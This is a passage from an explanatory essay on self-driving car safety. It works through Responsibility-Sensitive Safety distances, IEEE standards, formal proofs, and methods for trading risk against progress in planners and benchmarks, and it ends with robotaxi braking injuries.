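Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based RSS on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In practice, drivers rely on assumptions about the worst that others are likely to do, and RSS puts numbers on these assumptions.

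The rules are meant to be sound, useful and verifiable. Sound rules match how people understand the duty of care, and nobody would crash if everybody followed them. Useful rules don't make the car drive so defensively that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. If the rules are verifiable, engineers can check that the car follows them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof because test driving takes too long. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a car's decisions cause no more than one death in a billion hours, and that the test would have to start again whenever somebody changed the planning software.

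In everyday terms, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask five things of a driver:

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when changing lanes.
3. Do not insist on right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Slow down or take extra care wherever parked cars or buildings block the view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

### The safe following distance

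To turn the rule about hitting someone from behind into a number, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work through a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The car behind takes a moment to respond and happens to be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, less hard than the car in front, until it stops. The distance between them is safe if they never touch, which requires a gap of at least

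$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

where:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- $b_r$ is the least braking that the rear car will apply once it responds.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

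Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² at most during that time, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car travels 25 metres while stopping, so the gap has to be about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, a gap of about 24 metres is enough.

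The gap also determines how much traffic a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap $d$, then $3{,}600v/(d+5)$ cars pass each hour:

| Hardest braking expected from the car in front | Braking by the rear car | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 43 m | about 1,500 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 24 m | about 2,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 48 m | about 1,350 |
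| 10 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 29 m | about 2,100 |
| No limit | 4 m/s² | 68 m | about 1,000 |
| No limit | 6 m/s² | 49 m | about 1,350 |

Engineers therefore balance safety against usefulness when they set the parameters. If the car is set to brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4, the lane carries two thirds more traffic, but passengers get harsher stops and the driver behind has less time to react. If the rule sets no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

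In the 43-metre example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds nearly 4 metres to the gap. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where any delay in the connection would lengthen the response time $\rho$.

### What the car must do, and what follows from it

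Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the car must then make a proper response. When following another car, it may accelerate by up to $a$ during the response time, but then it must brake by at least $b_r$ until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it must not start moving.

The proof that this works is short. A car that sets off at a safe distance can't hit the car in front while the distance stays safe. When the gap first becomes too short, the car still has just enough room to respond and stop, because that is how the formula defines the safe distance. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops, and it can't set off again until the gap is safe. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation on the trip.

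RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, with a small margin because no car drives perfectly straight. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If they were already in the same lane and the gap shrank, the car behind has to brake. If they were side by side and one drifted toward the other, that car has to stop drifting.

When many cars are nearby, the software works out the proper response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation quick, but it works only because the responses never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a contradiction could easily arise if a car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

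If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must brake or swerve to avoid the crash if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. Having priority does not excuse a collision either. A car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction if it has enough room.

If all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no collisions. Since people don't, the guarantee for a single car is only that it will not cause a crash, where causing one means failing to make the proper response. Others can still hit it, as they can hit the hemmed-in car on a multi-lane road. If the car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum $b_f$, the proof no longer applies and the rear car may run into it.

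Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that fixed safety rules give manufacturers a clear limit to their liability, which they badly want. A company that has followed the rules can say that somebody else was responsible. It therefore benefits from lenient parameter values, which is a good reason for someone else to set them.

### Who sets the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values used in the safety rules. They would allow different values for self-driving cars and human drivers, because a computer usually responds faster. They would also allow different values for wet or icy roads.

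The closest thing to a common standard is IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022. It tells developers which assumptions about other road users their safety models must include. When one car follows another, the model must include a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. According to slides by IEEE (2022), the limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The slides include scenarios such as a pedestrian crossing against the signal or a vehicle hidden behind a bus, and list the assumptions needed for each type of road user.

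But the slides give the limits as symbols, such as $\beta_{\max}$ for braking, without numbers. According to the slides, only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk, yet two companies could both use it and keep different gaps, one of 24 metres and the other of 43 metres.

IEEE found only two precedents in regulation. A German rule lets a self-driving system assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping classes braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and IEEE takes this as a sign of what is foreseeable. In the example where the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap must be 48 metres if the car in front is expected to brake at up to 10 m/s², but only 28 metres if the limit is 5 m/s².

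The numbers for pedestrians vary even more. In one study in IEEE's review of the literature, people crossing outside a crosswalk averaged 1.8 m/s, with a maximum of 4.6 m/s. Another entry gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about Usain Bolt's top speed. For a child who appears 2 metres to the side of the car's path, the formula would allow the car to drive at about 33 mph if the assumed pedestrian speed were 1.8 m/s, 8 mph if it were 4.6 m/s, and not at all if it were 12.4 m/s.

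A later document, IEEE (2024), helps developers find the missing numbers by describing ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as it unfolds and check them afterwards. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard, the group has completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, that has not yet been published. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the whole system is safe.

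Developers can also estimate the values from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how other vehicles will move, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their past movements, with separate settings for highways and cities. This makes the system less conservative. Setting $b_f$ this way for a car's own safety rules would be risky, however, because emergency stops are rare and the recorded traffic may not include one.

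### When other drivers take the gap

A 43-metre gap leaves plenty of room for another car. Suppose a 5-metre car moves into the middle of it at the same speed, leaving the self-driving car with 19 metres in front. Under RSS, the other driver created the danger and should have stopped moving sideways. But the self-driving car still has to drop back 24 metres to restore a safe distance.

That delays the passenger by only 1.2 seconds. However, if the car slows by 1 m/s, it takes 24 seconds to reopen the gap, and another driver may have moved into it by then. Everyone behind also has to slow down. A 24-metre gap would leave a car that moved in only about 9 metres at each end, so fewer drivers would probably try it.

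A driver who followed RSS would not enter either gap. To move into a lane at the same speed as the traffic, a car needs a safe distance both in front and behind, a total of about 91 metres with the gentler braking and 53 metres with the harder braking. A self-driving car that follows this rule when others ignore it will keep giving up space and find it hard to claim any. How often people cut in doesn't affect the safety proof, but it does affect how useful the car is, so a company needs to measure it on the roads where its cars drive.

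### Checking the proof by computer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and such proofs can contain mistakes. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about software that controls moving objects. They described two cars that repeatedly choose any acceleration the rules permit, and proved that no sequence of choices leads to a collision. The key step shows that the point where the rear car could stop never passes the point where the front car could stop. They proved the same for two cars driving towards each other in one lane.

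They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible. With any shorter gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. A company therefore can't shorten the gap through better mathematics alone. It has to change the parameters or give the car another way to avoid a crash. Hasuo cites work that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which permits a shorter gap.

A proof about a model is useful only if the real software behaves like the model. Strauss and Mitsch therefore translated their models into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and generated a monitor that checks whether the cars follow the rules. In one test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm while a proper response could still have prevented the collision.

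The work covers motion along the lane but not sideways, where a car can change direction without stopping and the same proof doesn't carry over directly. It also leaves out tyre friction, which would have made the equations much harder.

Hasuo identifies a larger gap, which is that every driving scenario, such as following, crossing or merging, needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of scenarios. He thinks the work is worthwhile because a proven rule stays proven, so the collection of proven rules can only grow. Each proof also excludes some physically possible events, and Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly.

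### Checking what the rules permit

KeYmaera X can show that a rule prevents collisions, but not whether it is a good rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined that question by translating RSS into a deontic logic, a logic for reasoning about what someone ought to do. Ordinary logic is a poor fit because whatever is necessarily true is true, whereas people often fail to do what they ought to.

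They found the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding other people's crashes too vague to translate. Their first version of the rule on right of way said that a car ought not to proceed unless everybody else has given way. But under the logic they used, if a car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, it ought to make everybody else give way, which is unreasonable. They changed the rule to say that a car ought not to go if it hasn't been given right of way. They then had to add that the group of cars must give right of way to someone, since otherwise the cars would all wait forever.

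Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious objection is that RSS checks each pair of cars separately. A car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind brake too, until a third driver runs into the second. RSS makes each car responsible only for crashes between itself and others, so under RSS the first car has done nothing wrong. They show that in their logic, allowing a car not to refrain from helping to cause a crash is the same as allowing it to help cause one.

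A self-driving car that can foresee the crash and easily avoid provoking it should do so, whoever would be at fault. Mobileye could correctly answer that the third driver would have stopped in time if he had kept a safe distance. That may settle who pays, but it doesn't excuse the car from avoiding the crash.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the opposite problem. RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car helps other road users by departing from its proper response. Both objections suggest that compliance with RSS is useful evidence in a crash investigation but shouldn't decide the outcome.

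### The dispute over provably safe cars

Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, used RSS to defend Dalrymple and colleagues' broader proposal that engineers can prove AI systems safe. In his plan, the car runs on a small operating-system core that engineers have proved free of certain faults. Its sensors have known failure rates and back each other up. On top of these layers, RSS limits what the car may do. If each layer works, he argues, engineers can prove an upper limit on the risk that the car causes a crash.

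Readers objected in the comments. One called the post a misrepresentation because Manheim had written that if everyone obeyed the rules, the cars would only have accidents when their sensors were wrong. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, meteors and lightning. He maintained that the right test was whether the cars caused accidents. Nobody expects a careful human driver to avoid every crash, and a system that prevented all harm would need control over everybody else.

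Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do cover pedestrians in RSS, contrary to the same reader's claim. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres from someone standing in the road. This figure assumes that the person accelerates at up to 2 m/s² for half a second before responding, then slows down at the same rate. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the car should not enter the runner's path within about 15 metres, but their formula gives only about 5 under the same assumptions.

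The reader's stronger objection was that RSS in effect assumes pedestrians follow RSS too. If a runner fails to stop and hits a car that entered her path from further away, RSS makes her responsible. If a pedestrian at a red signal steps off the pavement too close to a car, the car isn't responsible either, and RSS allowed it to approach at normal speed. Manheim's reply that these cars did not cause the crash is reasonable for adults. It is much less convincing for a toddler, because a toddler can't know the rules and a careful driver would expect a toddler to break them.

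Another objection is that the car may misjudge how well it can brake on a slippery road. Suppose it keeps a 24-metre gap because it expects to brake at 6 m/s², but it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet patch while the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road. It would then need a 43-metre gap, and could hit the car in front at up to 28 mph. Manheim says that engineers already deal with such problems through failure rates and testing. They do, but these methods estimate how often the assumption fails, and the proof can be no more reliable than that estimate.

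Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, points out that a car will meet things its designers never thought of, including new kinds of personal transport whose riders move unpredictably. The software can respond cautiously only if it detects that something is unfamiliar, and Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which RSS can't guarantee that a car won't hit the vehicle in front because the car has failed to detect it.

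Manheim agreed with Dietterich about the general case but defended his narrower claim. He replied that code no hacker can break into is still worth having, even though it won't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and renamed the post.

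### Can a filter leave the car able to drive?

Modern self-driving cars rely on neural networks, which nobody can verify in the way Manheim describes. He therefore proposes to let a neural network drive and have a simpler, proven program block any action that breaks the rules. Hasuo describes a similar design, in which a complex controller drives as long as the RSS conditions hold. When a condition is about to fail, a monitor hands control to a simple backup that carries out the proper response. The monitor may return control to the complex controller once the distance is safe.

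One commenter doubted this could work, arguing that either the filter would block so much that the car couldn't drive well, or its designers would fail to prove that the actions it allowed were safe. Manheim replied that most of the rules are easy to check. Right of way is simple if the car recognises the situation, lane changes depend on a formula for distance, and otherwise the filter mainly has to limit speed. He conceded that avoiding other people's crashes is the hardest rule, but said the car can avoid being at fault without it.

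Manheim is right about following another car on a dry road. The check is one line of arithmetic, and the car can still drive, although it may have to leave a gap that other cars will fill. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. It uses distances closer to the physical limits to find crashes that a car could have avoided but didn't, though it accepts the wider margins for cars on the road.

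The commenter's doubt is more serious where no proven rule exists. In Hasuo's design, the complex controller then keeps the car moving on a best-effort basis, but the proof does not cover what it does. The designers could instead make the car stop whenever it meets a scene without a proven rule, but so many scenes are still uncovered that it would stop often, sometimes where stopping is dangerous.

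## Ranking and weighing rules that conflict

A self-driving car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for now. The car can wait behind the cyclist, which makes the passenger late; squeeze past within its own lane, which endangers the cyclist; or cross the line to leave plenty of room, which breaks the law. RSS sets fixed limits on how close the car may come to other road users but does not cover painted lines.

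Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed this case to 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They asked the experts what everyone on the road would do next. Some expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its programmers had made it obey the law. Others thought the person in the car would lose patience, take the wheel and overtake, which can't happen in a robotaxi.

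Some experts also volunteered what the car should do. Only one, a specialist in law, wanted it to stay behind the cyclist. Several wanted it to cross the line, arguing that a car crawling behind a cyclist disrupts traffic, which creates its own risks, and makes the cyclist uncomfortable. The researchers had not asked everyone that question, so these counts don't show what most of the experts thought. But "safety first" doesn't settle the case, because experts gave safety as a reason both for waiting and for overtaking.

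The experts also did not treat all traffic rules alike. One would let a car break the speed limit to match the traffic where that was safer, but wanted it to follow the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them. Another pointed out that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in such a case. An exception like that resolves the conflict in advance, but only for cases that lawmakers foresaw.

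Crossing the line is also riskier than it looks when the oncoming lane is empty. If the car is doing 30 mph and the cyclist 15 mph, and the car has to gain 30 metres to get past, overtaking takes about 4.5 seconds and 60 metres of road. An oncoming car at 30 mph would cover another 60 metres in that time, so the self-driving car needs to see at least 120 metres ahead.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. The car must always put safety first. It may act pragmatically where strict obedience to the law would sacrifice comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided that safety is "fully maintained". Obeying the law remains the default. But overtaking nearly always adds some risk, so a car that applied the safety condition literally would hardly ever cross the line to overtake. If a small extra risk is acceptable, someone has to set a limit on it.

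### A strict order of priority

Engineers have three main ways to make such a decision. They can rank the rules, add up penalties for breaking them, or set a limit on risk and let the car make as much progress as it can within that limit. To compare these methods, suppose the stretch of road takes one minute at the car's normal speed and two minutes behind the cyclist.

| Action | Delay | Expected deaths per 100 million encounters |
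|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 minute | 1 |
| Squeeze past in the same lane | None | 50 |
| Cross the line, opposite lane empty | None | 2 |
| Cross the line, opposite lane busy | None | 1,000 |

A rulebook lists the rules in order of importance. The planner compares the available actions on the first rule and moves to the next only if they tie. If the risk of death ranks first, road markings second and delay third, the car waits.

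The car would also wait if crossing the line caused only 1.01 deaths per 100 million encounters. Waiting would then prevent one death in 10 billion encounters and add 10 billion minutes of delay, or about 19,000 years. No delay, however long, can outweigh even a trivial gain in safety. Two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the lower-ranked rules would almost never affect what the car does.

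Engineers can create ties by turning the top rule into a threshold, such as leaving at least 1.5 metres beside a cyclist. Waiting behind the cyclist and crossing a solid line to pass both satisfy it, so the choice depends on the next rule. If that rule concerns road markings, the car waits however long the line goes on. If it concerns delay, the car will cross the line to save one second. Neither order produces the sensible behaviour, which is to cross only when the delay would be long. Wu and Lyu (2026) also object, in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, that a fixed order prevents trade-offs that depend on the context.

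Ranking protects the cyclist, because passengers' delays can't outweigh her safety, however many passengers are delayed. A ranking is also easy to publish and check.

### Adding up the costs

With a weighted sum, the planner multiplies each cost by a weight and picks the action with the lowest total. At the official US prices for time and life, one death counts the same as about 38 million minutes of delay. With these weights, the total for waiting is equivalent to 1.38 minutes of delay for one passenger, compared with 0.76 for crossing into the empty lane and 19 for squeezing past. The car therefore crosses the line, as most of the experts who gave an opinion would have wanted.

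If the opposite lane is busy, the car waits. If the vehicle is instead a minibus with 20 people on board, waiting counts as a loss of 20.38 minutes and squeezing past still counts as 19, so the minibus squeezes past. The danger to the cyclist is then 50 times what it would be if the minibus waited, and she gains nothing from the time saved. If her risk is counted double, the minibus still squeezes past once it has 38 passengers.

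Planners in real research systems have more terms. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) scores each possible path by adding up weighted penalties for straying from the planned path (the tracking term), departing from the desired speed, steering sharply, accelerating or turning the wheel abruptly, and risking a collision. A planner like this may have no rule about leaving room for a cyclist. The collision term pushes the car away from the cyclist, while the tracking term pulls it back towards the centre of its lane. An engineer who raises the tracking weight to stop the car wandering will also make it pass cyclists more closely.

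In this system, passengers can change the weights by saying things like "Please be quick". A language model turns the request into six whole numbers from 1 to 10, one of them for collision risk, and the software divides each number by the average of all six. Suppose all six are 5 and the model raises the number for speed to 10. The average rises to 5.83, so the weight on collision risk falls by 14% although nobody chose to lower it. The passenger, but not the cyclist, has to approve a plain description of the change before it takes effect.

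### Capping the risk

A risk cap avoids the minibus problem. If $P(a)$ is the risk of action $a$ and $\varepsilon$ is the highest risk allowed, the car solves

$$\max_a \ \text{progress}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(a) \le \varepsilon$$

With a cap of 5 deaths per 100 million encounters, the car may cross into an empty lane but may not squeeze past, however many people are on board. The three methods compare as follows:

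| Method | Opposite lane empty, 1 passenger | Opposite lane busy, 1 passenger | Opposite lane busy, 20 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, risk first | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Weighted sum | Cross | Wait | Squeeze past |
| Risk cap of 5 | Cross | Wait | Wait |

The cap gives the best answers here, but only because the invented risks happen to fall on either side of it. Below the cap, the rule does not favor safer actions. If the car could cross now at a risk of 4, or wait three seconds for a better view and cross at a risk of 2, it would cross now. The cap also forbids an action with a risk of 5.1, even if the alternative is to block the road for an hour. A cap below 1 would forbid even waiting, leaving the car with no permitted action.

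A cap on the risk of each manoeuvre also doesn't limit the total risk of a trip. A car that overtakes ten cyclists could take ten times the risk permitted for one manoeuvre. Engineers could cap the risk of the whole trip instead, but the car might then stay behind the tenth cyclist only because passing the other nine had used up the allowance.

Combining a cap with a weight solves some of these problems. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues penalize every increase in collision probability, and add a very large fixed penalty above 5%, which the passenger can't change. The car therefore still has a reason to prefer the safer of two permitted paths. If every path is above 5%, the fixed penalty applies to all of them and cancels out, so the car can still choose the least dangerous one. But 5% is far too high a risk to accept when overtaking a cyclist, so the weight has to keep the risk well below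 that. A car that took a 4% risk each time would hit one cyclist in 25.

### Relaxing rules that cannot all be kept

All three methods assume that at least one action is acceptable. When engineers write every rule as a strict constraint, there may be no such action, and the planner then typically stops the car. Wu and Lyu try to avoid this by letting the car break some rules, but as little as possible.

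They write the rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance. Each rule $i$ has a score $\rho_i$, which is positive if the car keeps the rule with room to spare and negative if it breaks it. With a rule to leave 1.5 metres beside a cyclist, passing at 1.7 metres scores 0.2 and passing at 0.9 metres scores −0.6. Engineers then divide the rules into non-negotiable and negotiable ones. The planner gives each negotiable rule an allowance $\delta_i$ and looks for the smallest total:

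$$\min \sum_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_i \ge -\delta_i, \quad \delta_i \ge 0$$

The smallest total allowance may not identify a single action. Suppose the car can leave a cyclist only 0.9 metres if it stays in its lane. It could pass at that distance and fall 0.6 metres short of the clearance rule, or cross the line by 0.6 metres and leave the full 1.5. It could also cross by less and leave somewhat less than 1.5 metres. The total is 0.6 metres in each case, but the choice matters a great deal to the cyclist. Adding the allowances is itself a weighted sum, in which crossing the line by a metre counts the same as leaving a metre too little clearance.

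Different actions can tie, so Wu and Lyu add a stage that considers their consequences. For each nearby road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity and by that road user's vulnerability. It minimises the risk to one road user while capping the risks to the others, then repeats this with different caps. It keeps the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which no other option it found lowers one risk without raising another.

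If the opposite lane is empty, crossing the line is better than squeezing past the cyclist because it is safer for the cyclist and no worse for anyone else. If a car is coming, crossing protects the cyclist but endangers the oncoming driver. Neither option is then better for everyone, so several may remain. Wu and Lyu choose the one closest to what the car's ordinary controller would have done, which makes that controller another default driver.

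They tested the method in two simulated scenes. In one, the car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. If the car breaks the rules as little as possible, it edges slightly into an emergency lane that it is not supposed to use. It accelerates and moves further into that lane, out of the way, if it also takes the risks into account. The second response is plainly better, so breaking a rule as little as possible can be the wrong goal. But two scenes are too few to tell how often the method would choose badly in traffic.

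In the other scene, an ambulance approaches from behind as a pedestrian steps out in front. The only non-negotiable rule is to stay within the drivable area. Keeping two metres from the pedestrian and reaching the destination are both negotiable. Choosing which rules are negotiable therefore matters at least as much as the mathematics.

The method's measure of severity is also questionable. It depends on the masses of both parties as well as their relative speed, so a pedestrian's low mass reduces the score. With the masses and vulnerability values in the paper, hitting an ambulance counts as nearly six times as bad as hitting a pedestrian at the same relative speed. This does not affect which options are Pareto-optimal, because the planner never adds one party's risk to another's. But if an engineer reused the figures in a weighted sum, the result would strongly favor hitting the pedestrian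 over the ambulance.

### The exchange rate in a benchmark score

Engineers who never set a price on risk may still use one when they measure progress. NAVSIM is a benchmark that tests driving software on recorded traffic scenes. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, describe its score in a form that amounts to

$$\text{score} = N \times A \times \left(\tfrac{5}{12}P + \tfrac{7}{12}B\right)$$

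$N$ is 1 if the car has no collision and normally 0 if it has one. $A$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. $P$ is its progress, from 0 to 1, and $B$ combines the remaining qualities, such as comfort and keeping clear of imminent collisions.

A collision sets the whole score to zero, but software that maximised the expected score would still accept up to about a 42% chance of collision in return for full progress. A car that stands still in perfect safety and comfort has $P = 0$ and $B = 1$, so it scores 7/12, or about 0.58. A car that makes full progress scores 1 if it gets through and 0 if it crashes. If the probability of a crash is $p$, its expected score is $1 - p$, which is higher than 7/12 whenever $p$ is below 5/12, or about 42%.

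Some collisions set $N$ to one half instead of zero. If all of them did, the acceptable chance of a collision would rise from 42% to 83%. In the second version of the benchmark, progress has a weight of 5/16, which lowers the 42% to 31%.

NAVSIM's score compares driving software and was not designed as a rule for making decisions. Once the simulation has run and the outcome of each path is certain, crashing always scores less than standing still. The exchange rate appears only when a planner has to act before the outcome is certain, which is always the case on a road. This matters because researchers now use the score as a reward in training.

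### Training for safety first

Ye and colleagues did this with AutoDrive-P³, a planner built on a model that handles both images and text. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries several paths in each scene and becomes more likely to choose those that earn a higher reward.

They compared two rewards. The progress-oriented reward was the NAVSIM score itself. The safety-oriented one was zero if the car crashed or left the drivable area, and otherwise depended on its safety scores and on how close it finished to where a human driver had. The results, out of 100, depended heavily on the order of training:

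| Training after imitation | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reward only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety reward only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety, then progress | 98.9 | 97.7 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Progress, then safety | 98.6 | 97.3 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

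The car trained by imitation already tended to brake early and stop short of where a person would have gone. Training it on the safety reward alone barely changed its progress score, which went from 81.7 to 81.5. Safety training preserved the hesitation because the car tried only paths close to those it already treated as safe. Training for safety and then progress raised the score only to 83.7. In the paper's example scenes, the car trained in this order drives safely but ends up behind the one trained for progress first.

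Training the car directly to maximise its NAVSIM score made it drive more boldly but lowered the score, from 87.8 after imitation training to 85.7. The way the score weighs progress against safety can't fully explain this result, since the car lost more points through crashes than it gained through progress. Ye and colleagues think progress was the easiest part of the score to improve.

They conclude that training for progress and then safety gives the best balance. This is true under the benchmark's weighting of progress and collisions, but that car also collides slightly more often than the one trained in the opposite order. The difference of 0.3 points means at least three more collisions in 1,000 scenes. Each planned path lasts four seconds, so 5.2 points more progress saves roughly 0.2 seconds per scene. Over all 1,000 scenes that is about three and a half minutes, or little more than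 a minute per extra collision. The scenes are simulated and some of the collisions may be minor, but nobody would accept that trade-off on a real road. The other car's slower progress is over-caution only if one accepts the benchmark's weighting.

With a second planner, ReCogDrive, the researchers' method scored higher on collision avoidance than training on both goals together (98.6 against 98.1) but lower on progress (85.9 against 86.5). Starting with progress therefore doesn't always produce a less cautious car. Two cars trained on similar goals can differ in caution because of the order of training, and a regulator would not see that order in a list of the goals.

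People who train a system by choosing which of two drives they prefer can also make it more cautious. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer one well away from it. The longer road is better for a car that steers imperfectly, but over-cautious for one that never makes a mistake. Their study found that people's beliefs about a system's abilities change which behaviour they prefer. Someone who underestimates how precisely a car can steer may therefore train it to wait behind cyclists it could pass safely.

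### Trade-offs in recorded driving

If a car is already driving as well as possible, it can become safer only by giving something up. Otherwise, engineers may be able to improve safety and usefulness together. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, looked for the point where this trade-off begins, using recordings of automated vehicles in Washington, D.C. Some were turning left at city intersections, and others were driver-assistance cars staying in one lane of a freeway.

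They gave each moment of driving a score from 0 to 1 for safety, efficiency and interaction, which they measured by how smoothly the car moved and braked. A moment was Pareto-optimal if no other moment was at least as good on all three scores and better on one. Only 43 moments qualified, or 0.23% of the total. Their average scores were also higher on every measure:

| Moments | Safety | Efficiency | Interaction |
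|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | 0.920 | 0.944 | 0.756 |
| All others | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.502 |

The 0.23% is weak evidence that the cars were usually well short of the limit and could have improved on all three measures together, because almost any large set of recordings would produce a similarly tiny percentage. If the three scores were independent random numbers, about 55 of the study's roughly 18,700 moments would be Pareto-optimal by chance, slightly more than the 43 in the data.

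The comparison also mixes different traffic conditions. A car on a clear road can easily score well on everything, but that doesn't show that a car surrounded by pedestrians could have done the same. To find the trade-off, researchers would need to compare different actions in the same situation, such as waiting behind the cyclist or crossing the line.

The study also does not measure delay. Its efficiency score is higher when the automated car follows the vehicle ahead closely and when its speed changes cause only a mild response from the vehicle behind. A car that follows more closely can therefore score as more efficient even if its passengers arrive no sooner.

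## When caution causes harm

Over-caution means slowing, stopping or refusing a manoeuvre when the risk avoided is smaller than the harm or delay caused. Passengers usually notice only a slow ride, but a needless stop can injure them, cause a crash behind the car or hold up an ambulance.

### Braking for things that are not there

The clearest evidence that braking alone injures people comes from the employees who sit behind the wheel during tests. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025 in the test cars of Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The count comes from records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator.

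Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, most of them from aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop, and in at least two other cases the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described repeated hard stops, sometimes for debris that did not exist. Some cars stopped suddenly because the self-driving system had shut itself down after an internal fault.

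Both companies fairly point out that the test cars drive millions of miles, but that doesn't give a rate for passengers. Test cars may run unfinished software, which would make their records look worse than the public service's. But a test driver sits upright and watches the road, while a passenger may be bent over a phone when the car brakes. Waymo's comparison with human drivers can't settle the matter because it counts only crashes, so it leaves out a passenger who sprains her neck when the car stops without hitting anything.

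### The driver behind

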